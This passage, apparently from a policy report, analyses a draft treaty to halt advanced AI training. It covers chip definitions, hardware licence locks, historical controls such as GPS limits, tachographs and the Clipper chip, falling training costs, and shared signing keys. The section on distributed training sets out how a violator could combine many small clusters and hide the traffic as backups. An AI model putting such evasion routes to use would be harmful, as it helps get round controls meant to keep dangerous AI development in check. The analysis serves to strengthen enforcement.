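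Aarne and Petrie don't give a numerical threshold for which chips would be covered. They say it depends on the agreement's purpose and the technology of the time, and offer the American rule as a starting point. They would set the threshold for registration fairly low, because keeping records costs little and makes it easier to add controls later. An international body would track new technology and propose changes, but governments would have to negotiate them. No lock could stop a country with its own chip factories from deciding that its latest chip wasn't covered.

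New kinds of processor could escape in different ways:

- **Wafer-scale processors** use almost a whole silicon wafer as one chip. Cerebras, an American company, advertises a peak speed for its third-generation processor about 126 times that of an H100, though the companies may not measure speed in the same way. A rule that counted chips would treat it as one. It also has no high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors who compared deliveries of that memory with finished chips would miss it.
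- **Optical processors** multiply numbers by combining beams of light. They may need no advanced transistors, so a rule based on the factory's process could leave them out.
- **Analogue processors** use electrical currents to represent numbers. They don't perform floating-point operations in the usual sense, and there is no obvious number of bits to enter into the American formula.
- **General-purpose processors** increasingly contain circuits for AI. If one had a tenth of an H100's speed, 160 of them would match the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, and many ordinary data centres have more processors than that.

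A better definition would describe what the processor can do. The treaty organisation could time how long a processor takes to train a standard set of small models, then convert the result into H100-equivalents. This would work whether the processor computes with light, currents or transistors. Manufacturers might tune their products to do badly on the test, so the organisation should keep some of the models secret and change them every year. It should also have the power to cover a new processor provisionally while governments discuss it.

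The definition would probably fail before the keys or the cryptography. The A800 suggests that this could happen within weeks of a new rule, and a product scoring just below the limit would be the sign. A new type of processor would take longer to arrive but could be harder to recognise, because its maker might sell it for scientific computing or telecommunications.

### Earlier controls built into devices

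Satellite-navigation receivers have had built-in limits for more than 30 years. Western governments feared that other countries would use commercial receivers to guide missiles, so CoCom, their Cold War export-control committee, restricted receivers that worked above about 18 km and faster than 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h). Manufacturers therefore wrote firmware that stopped giving positions beyond those limits. CoCom dissolved in 1994, but many receivers still have the cut-off, and the 35 countries of the Missile Technology Control Regime still restrict certain airborne receivers that work above 600 metres a second.

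The limit is easy to maintain because it needs no secret key and most customers never fly that high or fast. Companies obey it to keep their export business. It protects much less against a government, which can receive the same satellite signals and build its own receiver. By the early 2010s anyone could download open-source software that calculated positions without the cut-off. Manufacturers could change the firmware in new receivers but couldn't withdraw that software, so the rule has remained in place long after skilled engineers could get around it.

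The European digital tachograph is a closer comparison. It records how long lorry drivers work, and its adversaries are drivers and haulage companies that want to exceed the legal hours. The European Union has required it in new lorries since May 2006. Some drivers put magnets on the lorry's movement sensor so that the device recorded rest while they were driving. From October 2012, new devices had to compare the sensor's readings with a second source of movement data.

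In June 2019 new lorries began to carry a "smart" tachograph with satellite positioning, stronger cryptography and a radio link that lets the police check it from the roadside. Another version followed in August 2023. Operators of lorries on international routes had to replace first-generation digital devices by the end of 2024 and the 2019 version by August 2025. They could do this without replacing the lorries because a workshop can remove the device.

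The scheme also plans for key changes. A European authority certifies national authorities, which certify the devices and drivers' cards. The smart tachograph's rules require the European authority to replace its main key about every 17 years and sign the new key's certificate with the old key. Drivers' cards expire after five years, and workshops inspect the devices every two years. The newer signatures use elliptic curves, so quantum computers will eventually force another replacement.

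Copy protection on DVDs failed much sooner. It had to stop anyone who wanted to copy a film. The first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996, and in October 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous programmers released DeCSS, a program that unlocked the discs. They had obtained a key from a software player. Other programmers soon found that the encryption was weak enough to break without a stolen key. Film companies could stop using one player's key on new discs, but they couldn't alter discs they had already sold. Changing the encryption would have made new discs unplayable on existing machines.

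HDCP, the copy protection on HDMI video links, lasted about ten years. Intel published the first version in 2000. In 2001 Scott Crosby and colleagues showed that someone with the keys from about 40 devices could calculate the master key behind all of them. In September 2010 someone published the master key, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. The licensing body could block individual devices, but anyone with the master key could create new device identities. A second version with different cryptography had appeared in 2008, but it also needed corrections. Many older televisions couldn't accept the corrected version, so their owners needed new televisions to watch protected films in the highest quality.

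The tachograph and the navigation limit both apply to businesses that would lose something valuable by breaking the rules, since haulage companies need to use public roads and receiver manufacturers need to export. The tachograph also has inspectors, expiry dates and a device that workshops can replace. The video industry had none of these in people's homes, and a single published program or key was enough to help everyone get around its controls.

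An AI chip in an inspected data centre is much like a tachograph, provided that the coalition pays for inspections and new parts. Once a government expels the inspectors, its chips are more like DVDs in a private house, because the owner can ignore every later improvement to the controls and only needs to find a flaw in the version it already has.

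## Lowering the limits as training gets cheaper

The limits that the locks enforce will go out of date even if every lock works and governments replace the keys on time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP helps only while a forbidden system needs more than that. Once such a system can be trained on a cluster too small to need monitoring, locks on the large data centres no longer prevent it.

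Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for training by letting a network learn more from each operation. Better data also reduces it. Developers filter out poor text, use existing models to write practice material, or train a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example of this last method, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Researchers usually call improvements in both algorithms and data algorithmic progress. Ordinary computers also get faster, so one new machine can do the work of several old ones.

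Scher and colleagues base much of their case for restricting research on this trend. They assume that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of the clusters they monitor at the same rate, until even ordinary home computers could produce dangerous AI.

### From 16 chips to one

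Suppose 16 H100s are just enough to train a forbidden system in some fixed time. Call the yearly gain *r*, so that the system needs 1/*r* as many operations after one year and 1/*r*^*t* as many after *t* years. One chip can then do the job in the same time when *r*^*t* = 16, which gives

*t* = ln 16 / ln *r*.

At a threefold gain, this takes 2.5 years. A year later, the system would fit on a single RTX 4090 gaming card, which has about a third of an H100's speed.

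The same formula works for larger clusters, with the cluster's size in place of 16. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. The table starts from 10,000.

| Yearly gain | Years from 10,000 chips to 16 | Years from 16 chips to one | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 67.5 | 29.1 | 96.6 |
| 1.3× | 24.5 | 10.6 | 35.1 |
| 3× | 5.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
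| 6× | 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 10× | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 20× | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The formula assumes that chips never get faster than an H100. If their speed grows by a factor *s* each year, ln *r* becomes ln *r* + ln *s*. With a yearly gain of only 1.1×, a 30% yearly increase in chip speed would cut the 29 years to under eight. This is a good reason for the draft treaty to restrict research on better AI chips as well as algorithms.

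Memory could slow the process. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so holding one takes 13 H100s. Researchers would have to fit the same ability into a much smaller model and also train it with fewer operations. The formula also counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. On the other hand, the formula holds the training time fixed, and someone with one chip could run it 16 times as long.

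The gain will also vary from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. They note that governments would have plenty of warning of a steady trend but might have very little of a jump. A different approach to AI that needed far less computing could make the limits useless even sooner.

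### How fast training is getting cheaper

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered the main stage of training for language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it beside two similar estimates. The three imply that the computing needed halves every six to eight months. The other two lend the figure only limited support, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the other comes from the falling price of running models.

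Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of ability, and its main method gave a gain of 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. Another method, based on individual models that matched earlier ones with less computing, gave estimates from 2× to 400×.

In December 2025, a month after the draft treaty appeared, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote it, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The median rate of improvement across the levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

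Critics took such scattered results as a sign of an unreliable method, and suspected that two inefficient models had distorted them. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16×. Newer models may also do better partly because their developers tuned them for the tests. But one critic agreed that 3× was too low for what Scher was measuring.

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability with less computing once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the strongest models for a given amount of computing. Catch-up tends to be faster because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leader's output. It is also easier to measure, because researchers studying frontier progress have to estimate what old methods would have achieved with far more computing than anyone gave them.

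The catch-up rate is the better guide to how soon someone could recreate a model that existed when the ban began, but the frontier rate is better for a system nobody has built, since there is no finished model to learn from. The distinction matters less if the models that exist at signing are already close to the forbidden level, because they could still produce much of the training material.

Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for all stages of training falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At the tenfold rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after 14 months. The draft's threefold figure therefore looks too slow for planning, at least while research continues freely.

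### Whether progress needs large experiments

All these estimates come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips. A ban would end that growth and should reduce *r*, but researchers disagree about how much.

Some evidence suggests a sharp slowdown. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most improvement in the strongest models to more computing, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. Better methods shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. The paper found much larger gains below the frontier, where the computing needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. But it left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

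*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the growth in computing may itself explain much of the measured gain in efficiency. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. For the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If other innovations work the same way, a violator on a small cluster would gain less from them than the headline rates suggest. This evidence is limited, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extended the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

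Developers may also need large experiments to discover which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The history of individual ideas provides opposing evidence. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing went into developing each. A limit of eight H100s per researcher would still have allowed half of them, as would a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training. The paper concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The transformer's inventors, for example, trained their largest model in 2017 in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips.

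Half the innovations may provide much less than half the gain, and companies learned which ones mattered partly by using them in very large models. But people with small machines would have decades to keep trying, and the ban would fail if one of them succeeded. Limits on chips therefore seem likely to slow progress considerably but not stop it.

Two forecasting models give a rough idea of its size, though their figures are not direct measurements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that developers need four times as much research computing to double the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive.

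If a ban cut research computing to a hundredth of its previous level, the pace would fall tenfold on the first assumption and about sixfold on the second. A yearly gain of 3× would drop to between 1.12× and 1.19×, and a gain of 10× would drop to between 1.26× and 1.45×. It would then take between 7.5 and 25 years for the work of 16 chips to fit on one. Even at the slowest of these rates, the coalition would have to lower its limits during the ban.

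### Why the date of a stop matters

In 2026 a co-author of the AI Futures model used it to calculate what would happen if computing power for experiments and training stopped growing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model. The model's first major milestone is the "automated coder", which the AI Futures Project defines as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

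| When computing stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The earlier stop delays the automated coder by about nine years, and the later one by only about one. Developers keep the chips they already have when growth stops. Their computing power for experiments was roughly tripling each year, so two more years of growth would leave them with up to nine times as much computing power. They would also have better methods and less work left to do.

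The effect also builds slowly. When the stop begins, researchers keep the computing they already have and lose only the chips they would have received later. In the calculation, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from growth in computing for experiments. Without additional computing, progress in algorithms and data averages about half its normal speed over the following 12 years. Developers also can't make their training runs any larger, which accounts for the rest of the roughly fourfold slowdown. If the stop comes in 2029, the automated coder arrives before most of this loss has accumulated.

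These dates depend on the model's assumptions. It used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, who has moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the new date is right, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only 18 months before the milestone, much like the 2029 stop in the table. The delay might be closer to one year than to nine.

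The draft treaty would stop growth and also forbid most of the large experiments that developers now run, so if everyone obeyed, it should produce a longer delay than the model shows. The calculation is still a strong argument against waiting, because each year of growth leaves more chips and better methods for a later ban to control.

### Training across many small sites

Instead of waiting for training to get cheaper, a violator could combine several small clusters. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes. With no loss of efficiency, 63 sites with up to 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. If slow connections wasted half the computing, the same run would take 24 days.

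The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together over a network. The 63 sites would therefore be breaking the rules, but inspectors would have to find out that they were working together. Barnett cites a small group that trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of that model is 144 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit a second. If the sites exchanged copies every six hours, they could use connections far slower than 25 gigabits a second.

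The draft's memory limit is a better obstacle. An unmonitored cluster may have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simplest kind of distributed training, every site must hold the whole model, and ordinary training methods take about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A cluster at the limit could therefore hold about 80 billion parameters, just enough for a 72-billion-parameter model but not for a trillion-parameter one. Engineers can save memory or split the model between sites, but splitting it requires much more communication.

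If the memory limit weren't enough, Barnett suggests lowering the size limit on unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or having intelligence agencies do the searching. He concedes that a competent violator might deceive the internet providers. Sixty-three sites sending large encrypted files a few times a day could look much like companies making backups.

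Chips that have no lock, such as gaming cards and any hidden stock from before the ban, are a greater danger than locked chips, because locked chips still need their operating licences when they are scattered. Distributed training would let a violator combine small lots of chips without locks, each harmless on its own.

### Lower thresholds and wider registers

Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction that its own industry disliked.

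It would be better for the treaty to lower the limits by a fixed factor each year unless both countries agreed that training still took as much compute as before. To choose the factor, the technical body could train models of a fixed size every year with the best known methods and test them. If a model trained with 10^22 FLOP did as well as one that had needed 3 × 10^22 the year before, the year's gain in efficiency would be 3×. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to learn something about progress by examining the medium-sized runs they approve. Neither the tests nor the inspections would reveal a discovery that a government had kept secret.

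At a yearly gain of 3×, the prohibition threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring now starts, in just over four years. After ten years it would be 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which no inspectorate could enforce because one H100 can do that much computation in less than five hours. At 1.3×, the threshold would still be 7 × 10^22 after ten years and 5 × 10^21 after 20. A limit that falls this slowly looks manageable for one or two decades, although more and more university research would need approval.

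Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think the limit might have to drop from 16 H100s to eight, but they chose 16 partly because enforcement becomes much less feasible below it. If training efficiency improved 1.3× a year, a limit of 16 would have to fall to about one H100 in ten years. A firmware update could apply the new limit to locked chips, but owners of unlocked chips would have to declare clusters that were legal when they bought them.

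For that reason, the coalition should start registering small clusters before it needs to monitor them. Under the draft, members would make reasonable efforts to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but they wouldn't have to keep a full register. A register would be fairly cheap for data-centre chips. It would be much more intrusive for gaming cards, since shops would have to record every buyer's name and owners would have to report private sales. Some gaming cards would also go unregistered. If shops sold 30 million powerful cards a year, each a third as fast as an H100, and 1% escaped the register, the missing cards would amount to 100,000 H100-equivalents every year.

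### Restricting research

The other way to protect the limits is to reduce *r*. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse because published methods can't be made secret again.

The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training across scattered sites and research on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which members monitor, and prohibited research, which they may not fund, publish or teach. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general ability.

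American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Two governments could monitor that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Over 30 years, most of the original 5,000 would retire, and inspectors would have to work out who had learned enough to replace them.

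The restrictions would also greatly reduce freedom and useful research. Scientists would lose the right to publish some of their work, and some would lose their careers. American courts might strike down the rules. The United States treats certain nuclear-weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court never decided whether that rule was constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues admit that the restrictions might have to be somewhat broad within AI. They suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

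Such rules would probably slow open research considerably, because most researchers want a legal job and recognition for what they publish. The rules would do less to slow a government's classified programme. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let inspectors into such programmes even if they have nothing to hide. A team working on a new approach might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The coalition should therefore expect *r* to stay above 1, and it should keep lowering its limits even when published research shows no progress.

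### Controls on running models

If someone trained a dangerous model despite the ban, a limit on training would come too late. Barnett says inspectors would then have to detect forbidden jobs or confirm that chips ran only approved models. They would have to check far more places, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train might run on a few. Deleting the model wouldn't be a reliable solution either, because developers save many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone.

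Models can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models often give better answers when they use more computing on a problem, and a limit on training doesn't count that computing. Barnett thinks that dangerous amounts of it may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That may hold for some years, but more efficient models will need fewer chips to do the same work. Aguirre's proposed cap on how fast a model may run, 10^20 FLOP per second, wouldn't restrict small clusters, since it is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

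A model that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain. Its owner could use it to look for cheaper training methods without starting a prohibited training run, and interviews with human researchers would reveal little about this work. The coalition therefore has to set its training limit low enough to prevent anyone from training such a model, as well as the more powerful systems it might help build.

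If one gaming card were enough to train a dangerous system, Barnett thinks that controlling AI through computing would probably become infeasible. The coalition would have to either put locks on home computers and monitor how people used them, or give up enforcing the ban through chips. At the rates of progress estimated for recent years, it could face that choice within a decade, so it should decide in advance how much intrusion its members would accept.

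## Keeping governments and manufacturers in the scheme

Whoever signs the operating licences can stop every chip that needs one. Governments will buy such chips, and keep them under licence for decades, only if they can accept who holds that power.

### Who signs the licences

One state could sign all the chip licences. The United States could set this up fastest, since it already controls exports of most advanced AI chips, but other governments would then need Washington's permission every week to run their own data centres. Or each government could license the chips on its own territory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says this could help against smuggling and misuse, but warns that a government could abuse its power over individual users. A government could also license its own forbidden training run.

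The manufacturer could sign instead. Nvidia already signs its chips' firmware and has records of its sales, but it is subject to one country's laws and makes its money by selling chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lobbied American officials to loosen the limits on sales to China and won approval in 2026 to sell the H200 there, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports that he has since resigned. Nvidia has opened an independent inquiry into reports that foreign intelligence services had targeted him. The spying allegations have not been publicly proved, and China calls them slander, but a company whose keys could stop the world's AI chips would be an obvious target for intelligence services.

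Several states could also share the power, so that a licence would need more than one signature. The factory would still have to load the right public keys, and most AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to it but considers itself bound by its principles, and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

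### Any three of five

Suppose the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India each hold a private key, and every chip contains the five matching public keys. When a data centre requests a licence, the licensing body sends the same draft to all five governments. Each checks its own records, then signs or refuses. The chip counts each government once and starts work when it has three valid signatures. If China refuses and India replies late, the chip can still start with signatures from the other three.

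The governments could also share one key that none of them holds in full. Suppose the secret is 7, hidden in the formula 7 + 2*x* + *x*². Five governments each receive one of the formula's values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three can combine their values to recover the formula and therefore the 7, but two values are compatible with every possible secret. Real schemes use much larger numbers and can produce a signature without ever assembling the key. The chip then stores only one public key, which can stay the same when the membership changes, but the signature doesn't show the chip which governments signed.

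If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, any *k* of them can license chips even if the others object. Stopping renewals takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. The table shows the choices for five governments. The last column assumes weekly licences and a 1% chance each week that any given government fails to sign.

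| Signatures needed | Who can license chips alone | Refusals that stop renewals | Expected missed renewals in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one government | 5 | Almost none |
| 3 | Any three | 3 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Any four | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Only all five together | 1 | 51 |

In this example, a quorum of three out of five would let three allies, the United States, the European Union and Japan, license whatever they liked and cut off China, while China and India could do neither. To avoid both capture and deadlock, every bloc must hold fewer than half the keys. Seven governments with a quorum of four could tolerate two blocs of three, as long as the seventh government was neutral. With only two blocs and no neutral governments, no quorum would avoid both dangers.

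Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. They suggest that smaller states could share one key and vote on how to use it. But a veto lets the government most willing to take risks block any tightening of the rules. Licence renewals, like firmware extensions, should therefore need fewer signatures than rule changes.

When a member leaves a three-of-five scheme, any two of the remaining four can stop renewals. If a second member leaves, all three remaining governments must sign every time, and if a third leaves, the chips stop working. The remaining governments should also remove a departed member's key from the approved list, or it could keep signing. If changing the list takes four signatures, one ally of the departed member can block the removal. That seems tolerable, since the two still couldn't issue a licence, and a lower threshold would let three governments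 expel the other two.

### Leaving under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the member must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control approved by the treaty's executive council, or make them permanently inoperable. The council initially consists of the United States and China.

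A state that withdrew could still face what the draft calls protective actions, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for making a state give up so much when it leaves. They acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to police. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite United Nations sanctions.

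These terms could work against a small state that depends on trade, but they are much less credible against either council member. The United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, worth around $430 billion at H100 prices, and nobody could make it ship them abroad. The notice period also leaves enough time for a violation. An owner with 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year, so the largest clusters should lose their licences as soon as the state gives notice.

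Scher and colleagues list three stronger options that members could add:

- **Mutual off-switches** would let American and Chinese officials each permanently shut down the other's clusters. But a command might not reach a data centre that had cut its outside connections, and nobody could undo a mistaken shutdown.
- **Joint licences** would require approval from several members, so the others could stop a departing state's chips by withholding their signatures. This needs no message to reach the chips, and the members could resume signing if the state changed its mind.
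- **Data centres in third countries** would be within reach of confiscation if their owner left the treaty. The host would then have considerable power over both sides and could become a target in a war.

Joint licences look best for a long ban because members can reverse a refusal. Withdrawing would also hurt a country as soon as it missed a renewal, and no one would have to enter the country to enforce this.

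### Would a state accept chips that a rival can stop?

A government would have good reasons to refuse to sign. In a sanctions dispute, it could withhold its signature until it got a trade concession. In a war, it could try to stop the computers that run its enemy's hospitals, power grids and weapons. The treaty could forbid refusals for these reasons, but a chip without enough signatures would still stop.

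The United States and China might accept the arrangement if they had equal power over it. If every licence needed both countries' signatures, either could block the other's licences, but the other could retaliate at once. If both refused to sign and licences lasted one week, both countries' chips would drop into their slow mode within about a week. That would serve the ban fairly well, because neither country could use a war as cover for a forbidden training run. It would still seriously harm both economies and every other country whose chips needed the same signatures.

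A reserve of unused licences would give diplomats more time. A data centre with 90 days of licences could keep working through most trade disputes. But 10,000 diverted H100s could perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, so a large reserve could work with a limit near 10^27 FLOP but not with one near 10^24. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips always run in small, isolated clusters, and irrevocably permitting some jobs, such as running models that authorities have confirmed to be safe. Hospitals could then rely on licensed chips even if a foreign government stopped issuing licences.

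Joint control could also increase the advantage of a state that cheats successfully. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign everyone else's licences and become the only country with working AI data centres. Aarne and Petrie think this danger may make agreements based on inspection alone more stable, because every side could abandon the limits as soon as it detected cheating. Their argument favours a renewal quorum that one government can't block. The argument is weaker when the limit is 10^24 FLOP, because a large unlocked fleet can exceed that within hours, before anyone has responded.

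*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours restraint in principle but is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones. It also argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Two earlier disputes suggest how much distrust would have to be overcome.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the American government listen with legal authorisation. The National Security Agency had designed it. Each chip had its own key, split into two halves. Two federal agencies would each keep one half, and an investigator would need both to decrypt a call.

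Civil-liberties groups and technology companies objected that the US government could abuse its access. The encryption method was secret, so independent experts couldn't examine it freely. Splitting the key did little to reassure critics, because agencies of the same government held both halves. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also evade the control. The chip sent a field with each call that let investigators identify the key, but protected this field with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try up to 65,536 values until the receiving chip accepted a false field, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call was still encrypted, but investigators could no longer decrypt it.

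The public did not have to use the Clipper chip, and buyers could get other encryption without government access. The federal government was the main customer, and the scheme had effectively failed by 1996. The Clinton administration had not removed the alternatives. A ban on AI chips without the controls could do so, but governments with their own factories could still make such chips. The case also suggests that sharing keys among several holders reassures people only if they trust at least one holder to refuse an improper request.

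### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature location and remote-shutdown technology, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

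Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, then claimed that someone could use hardware backdoors to shut down the H20 remotely, and advised Chinese buyers to avoid the chip. *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, on dientuungdung.vn, reports that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors. In a blog post that August, Nvidia's chief security officer also argued against off-switches and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

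Nvidia had apparently expected strong demand. dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* reported that Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC in the week of the summons. According to Gândul, Nvidia said in a regulatory filing a year later, in August 2026, that it had sold few of its newly approved H200s to China because the Chinese government restricted the sales.

The backdoor allegation may have contributed to this, but it probably wasn't the only cause. Nvidia says China blocked American AI chips to protect its own industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. China would have had that motive even if its regulators had believed Nvidia's denial.

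A treaty would openly require the functions that China accused Nvidia of hiding. Negotiators would need to give China a veto over the use of these functions, publish the design, and let China place its own inspectors at the factory. Even then, China might prefer its own chips for commercial reasons, so the scheme should let each country manufacture chips, provided they have approved locks.

### The concentration of power

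The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett object that an indefinite ban would require dangerously centralized power. (A different Barnett wrote *The Closing Window*.) Matthew Barnett points out that governments still can't stop one another from becoming tax havens, and a country could gain far more by breaking an AI ban. As training gets cheaper, more people could break the ban, until its enforcers had to watch ordinary computers. Making every country comply might then require a world government with intrusive police powers, and perhaps war against countries that refused to join. Belrose argues that the institutions needed for a global pause would make permanent tyranny more likely.

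Barnett also thinks a temporary ban could easily become permanent. Germany, for example, suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse central data centres and the tracking of researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This argument would persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon and think its developers could control it. Others point to technologies that governments have restricted without building a police state. For example, American companies began no new nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, partly because regulation made them so expensive. But most such examples cover about 50 years at most, and general AI might be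 harder to restrict than reactors because people might eventually be able to build it on a home computer.

Limiting the scope of the controls is the most useful safeguard. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not personal devices. They compare a permanent right to small amounts of computing to a bill of rights, although they think building this right into the first versions would be very difficult. Shared keys would stop one government from acting alone to censor models or punish a company, but would not stop a group that agreed to do so. Open designs would let outsiders look for hidden functions.

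The draft treaty's review conferences are a weaker safeguard. All members could attend them every three years, but only the executive council could amend the treaty, and it could ignore the other members' recommendations. The non-proliferation treaty had a stronger check. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A fixed term for the AI ban would make governments justify the controls again, but it would also set a date on which the ban could lapse.

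The objection is fairly weak while the controls apply only to large data centres. It becomes much stronger if cheaper training leads to the controls being extended to home computers. The treaty should therefore forbid locks on personal devices from the start, so that governments would have to negotiate a new agreement before adding them.

### How commitment fades

Even governments that trust the scheme may lose interest in paying for it. If security features used 5% of a chip's capacity, a fleet of a million H100s would lose computing power worth $1.5 billion. Companies would pay that cost every year, while the benefit would be avoiding a disaster. They would have a strong reason to lobby for exemptions, especially if a competitor abroad already had one.

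The people who negotiated the ban will also leave. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can serve at most eight years, so at least four people would hold the post over 30 years. If the inspectorate lost 10% of its remaining original staff each year, only 12% of the original staff would be left after 20 years. Their successors would need written records of past cheating and regular practice in finding altered chips.

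Aarne and Petrie's model of why states stay in an agreement suggests how fading memory could weaken it. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first state to defect wins. Losing counts as zero, as does catastrophe. A state does better by staying if

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

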